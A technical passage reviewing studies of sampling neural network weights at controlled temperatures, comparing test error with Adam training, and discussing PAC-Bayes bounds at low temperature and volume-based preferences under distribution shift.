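Two studies from 2026 measured how test error depends on temperature. In *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) first had to stop minibatch noise from distorting the temperature. For each parameter, they estimated the variance of the minibatch noise and added Gaussian noise to bring the total variance to the level that Langevin dynamics requires. They also gave each parameter a fictitious mass, chosen so that minibatch noise was only a small part of the total and its correlations between parameters hardly mattered.

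They trained networks with 11,160, 101,610 and 1,006,110 parameters to sort noisy strings of 100 binary values into ten classes. For the smallest network, the new sampler's average loss, training error and weight size were within about 2% of those from exact Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples. For the largest, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo barely moved from its starting point while the new sampler explored freely, so the accuracy check covers only the smallest network.

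In the largest network, the average loss jumped at a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, as in a phase transition. At 10⁻⁷, below the transition, the samples misclassified 1.4% of the training examples and 17% of the test examples. From just above the transition up to 10⁻⁶, the test error stayed near 11.3%. It could hardly have been lower, because about a tenth of the inputs resemble another class more than their own. Adam reached 11.2% with early stopping, but overfitted if training continued. The sampler's error stayed low without early stopping, but using it still requires choosing a temperature.

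The energy is the mean loss and there were about five million examples, so the Bayesian posterior is at T = 2 × 10⁻⁷. The best range therefore runs from τ = 1 to τ = 5, and τ = 0.5 was clearly too cold. This is the reverse of the cold posterior effect. It fits the explanation based on curated labels, because nobody had removed the ambiguous examples from this artificial dataset.

The researchers repeated the test on 60,000 pictures of clothing, each reduced to 100 binary values. The test error was about 20% at every temperature from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to τ between 0.003 and 0.03, far colder than the posterior. Cold samples can therefore work well on this task, but the researchers didn't sample near τ = 1, so we can't tell whether they work best.

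In *Sampling weights at intermediate temperatures is optimal for training large language protein models*, Ghiringhelli, Zambon and Tiana (2026) applied the same sampler to three small networks that learned to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Two were transformers, the architecture behind language models. One had a single block and about 44,000 parameters, and the other had four blocks and 169,000. The third network, with 174,000 parameters, used simple pooling instead of attention.

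The first dataset contained artificial sequences designed to fold into the shape of one real protein, with 1,000 for training and 13,000 for testing. All three networks reached their lowest test error at a temperature slightly above the one at which the average loss rose fastest. At the best temperature, the error rate was lower than with early-stopped Adam by 1 percentage point for the small transformer, 2 for the larger one and 4 for the network without attention.

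The results on natural proteins were less consistent. Across ten protein families, sampling the larger transformer at its best temperature reduced the test error in three, left it unchanged in five and increased it in two. In three families, the best temperature was far below the transition.

The best temperature also depended on the purpose. Attention weights in such networks partly reveal which amino acids touch in the folded protein, although the networks aren't trained to predict this. The temperatures at which the weights best matched the true contacts were often higher than those best for filling in sequences. Ghiringhelli and colleagues suggest that large language models generalise well because their training stops in a similar intermediate range, but networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters are weak evidence for that.

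### Guarantees at low temperature

Real training often ends at a temperature close to zero, where the training error is tiny with true and random labels alike. Maurer and colleagues obtain useful bounds there by measuring the training error at higher temperatures too. Write β = 1/T, with the mean training error as the energy. The KL divergence from prior to Gibbs distribution, which determines the PAC-Bayes penalty, is

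KL = (area under the training-error curve from 0 to β) − β × (training error at β)

Suppose that, with true labels, the training error stays at 50% until β = 200 and then falls to zero. The area under the error curve is then 100, and the KL divergence is also 100 for any β above 200. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a standard PAC-Bayes bound limits the test error to about 7.6%. If random labels delay the fall until β = 20,000, the KL divergence is 10,000 and the bound is 71%, which is consistent with a true error of 50%.

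Cooling the system further doesn't weaken either bound, because a training error of zero adds nothing to the area. The two cases differ in how early the error falls as the system cools, which depends on the volume of the solutions. In this example, networks with no training errors occupy about e^(−100) of the prior with true labels and about e^(−10,000) with random ones. In experiments on handwritten digits and colour photographs, Maurer and colleagues found that their bounds were informative for true labels and remained valid for random ones.

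These bounds apply to Gibbs distributions and to Langevin samplers that approximate them. They don't cover a network trained with ordinary SGD, unless the distribution over weights that SGD produces is close enough to the Gibbs distribution.

### Solutions that agree on the training distribution

All these guarantees apply to new examples from the same source as the training data. Suppose in every training photograph, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. One network classifies by the animal and another by the background. Both have the same likelihood however many such photographs there are, so one can have a higher posterior probability only by occupying more volume.

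That preference can still be strong. If the solutions based on background have a learning coefficient λ smaller by 5, their odds grow as n⁵, apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 10,000 to a million examples then multiplies the odds by 10¹⁰, even though the extra examples provide no evidence about which rule is right for a cow on a beach. The volumes depend on the architecture and the prior. Fortuin (2026) argues more generally that simplicity is always relative to a prior or a way of representing the problem.

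A preference for volume can even make predictions worse when the inputs change. Consider a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 pixels that are black (zero) in every training image. The weights on those pixels don't affect the training loss, so they are as random in posterior samples as they are under the prior. If the prior has variance 1 and a damaged camera adds noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each of these pixels, a unit connected to all of them receives a random input with a standard deviation of 1. Gradient descent with weight decay would have shrunk these weights towards zero, so the noise would hardly matter. Wilson, in *When Bayesian Orthodoxy Can Go Wrong*, therefore re-examines robustness to changed inputs as a reason for using Bayesian methods.
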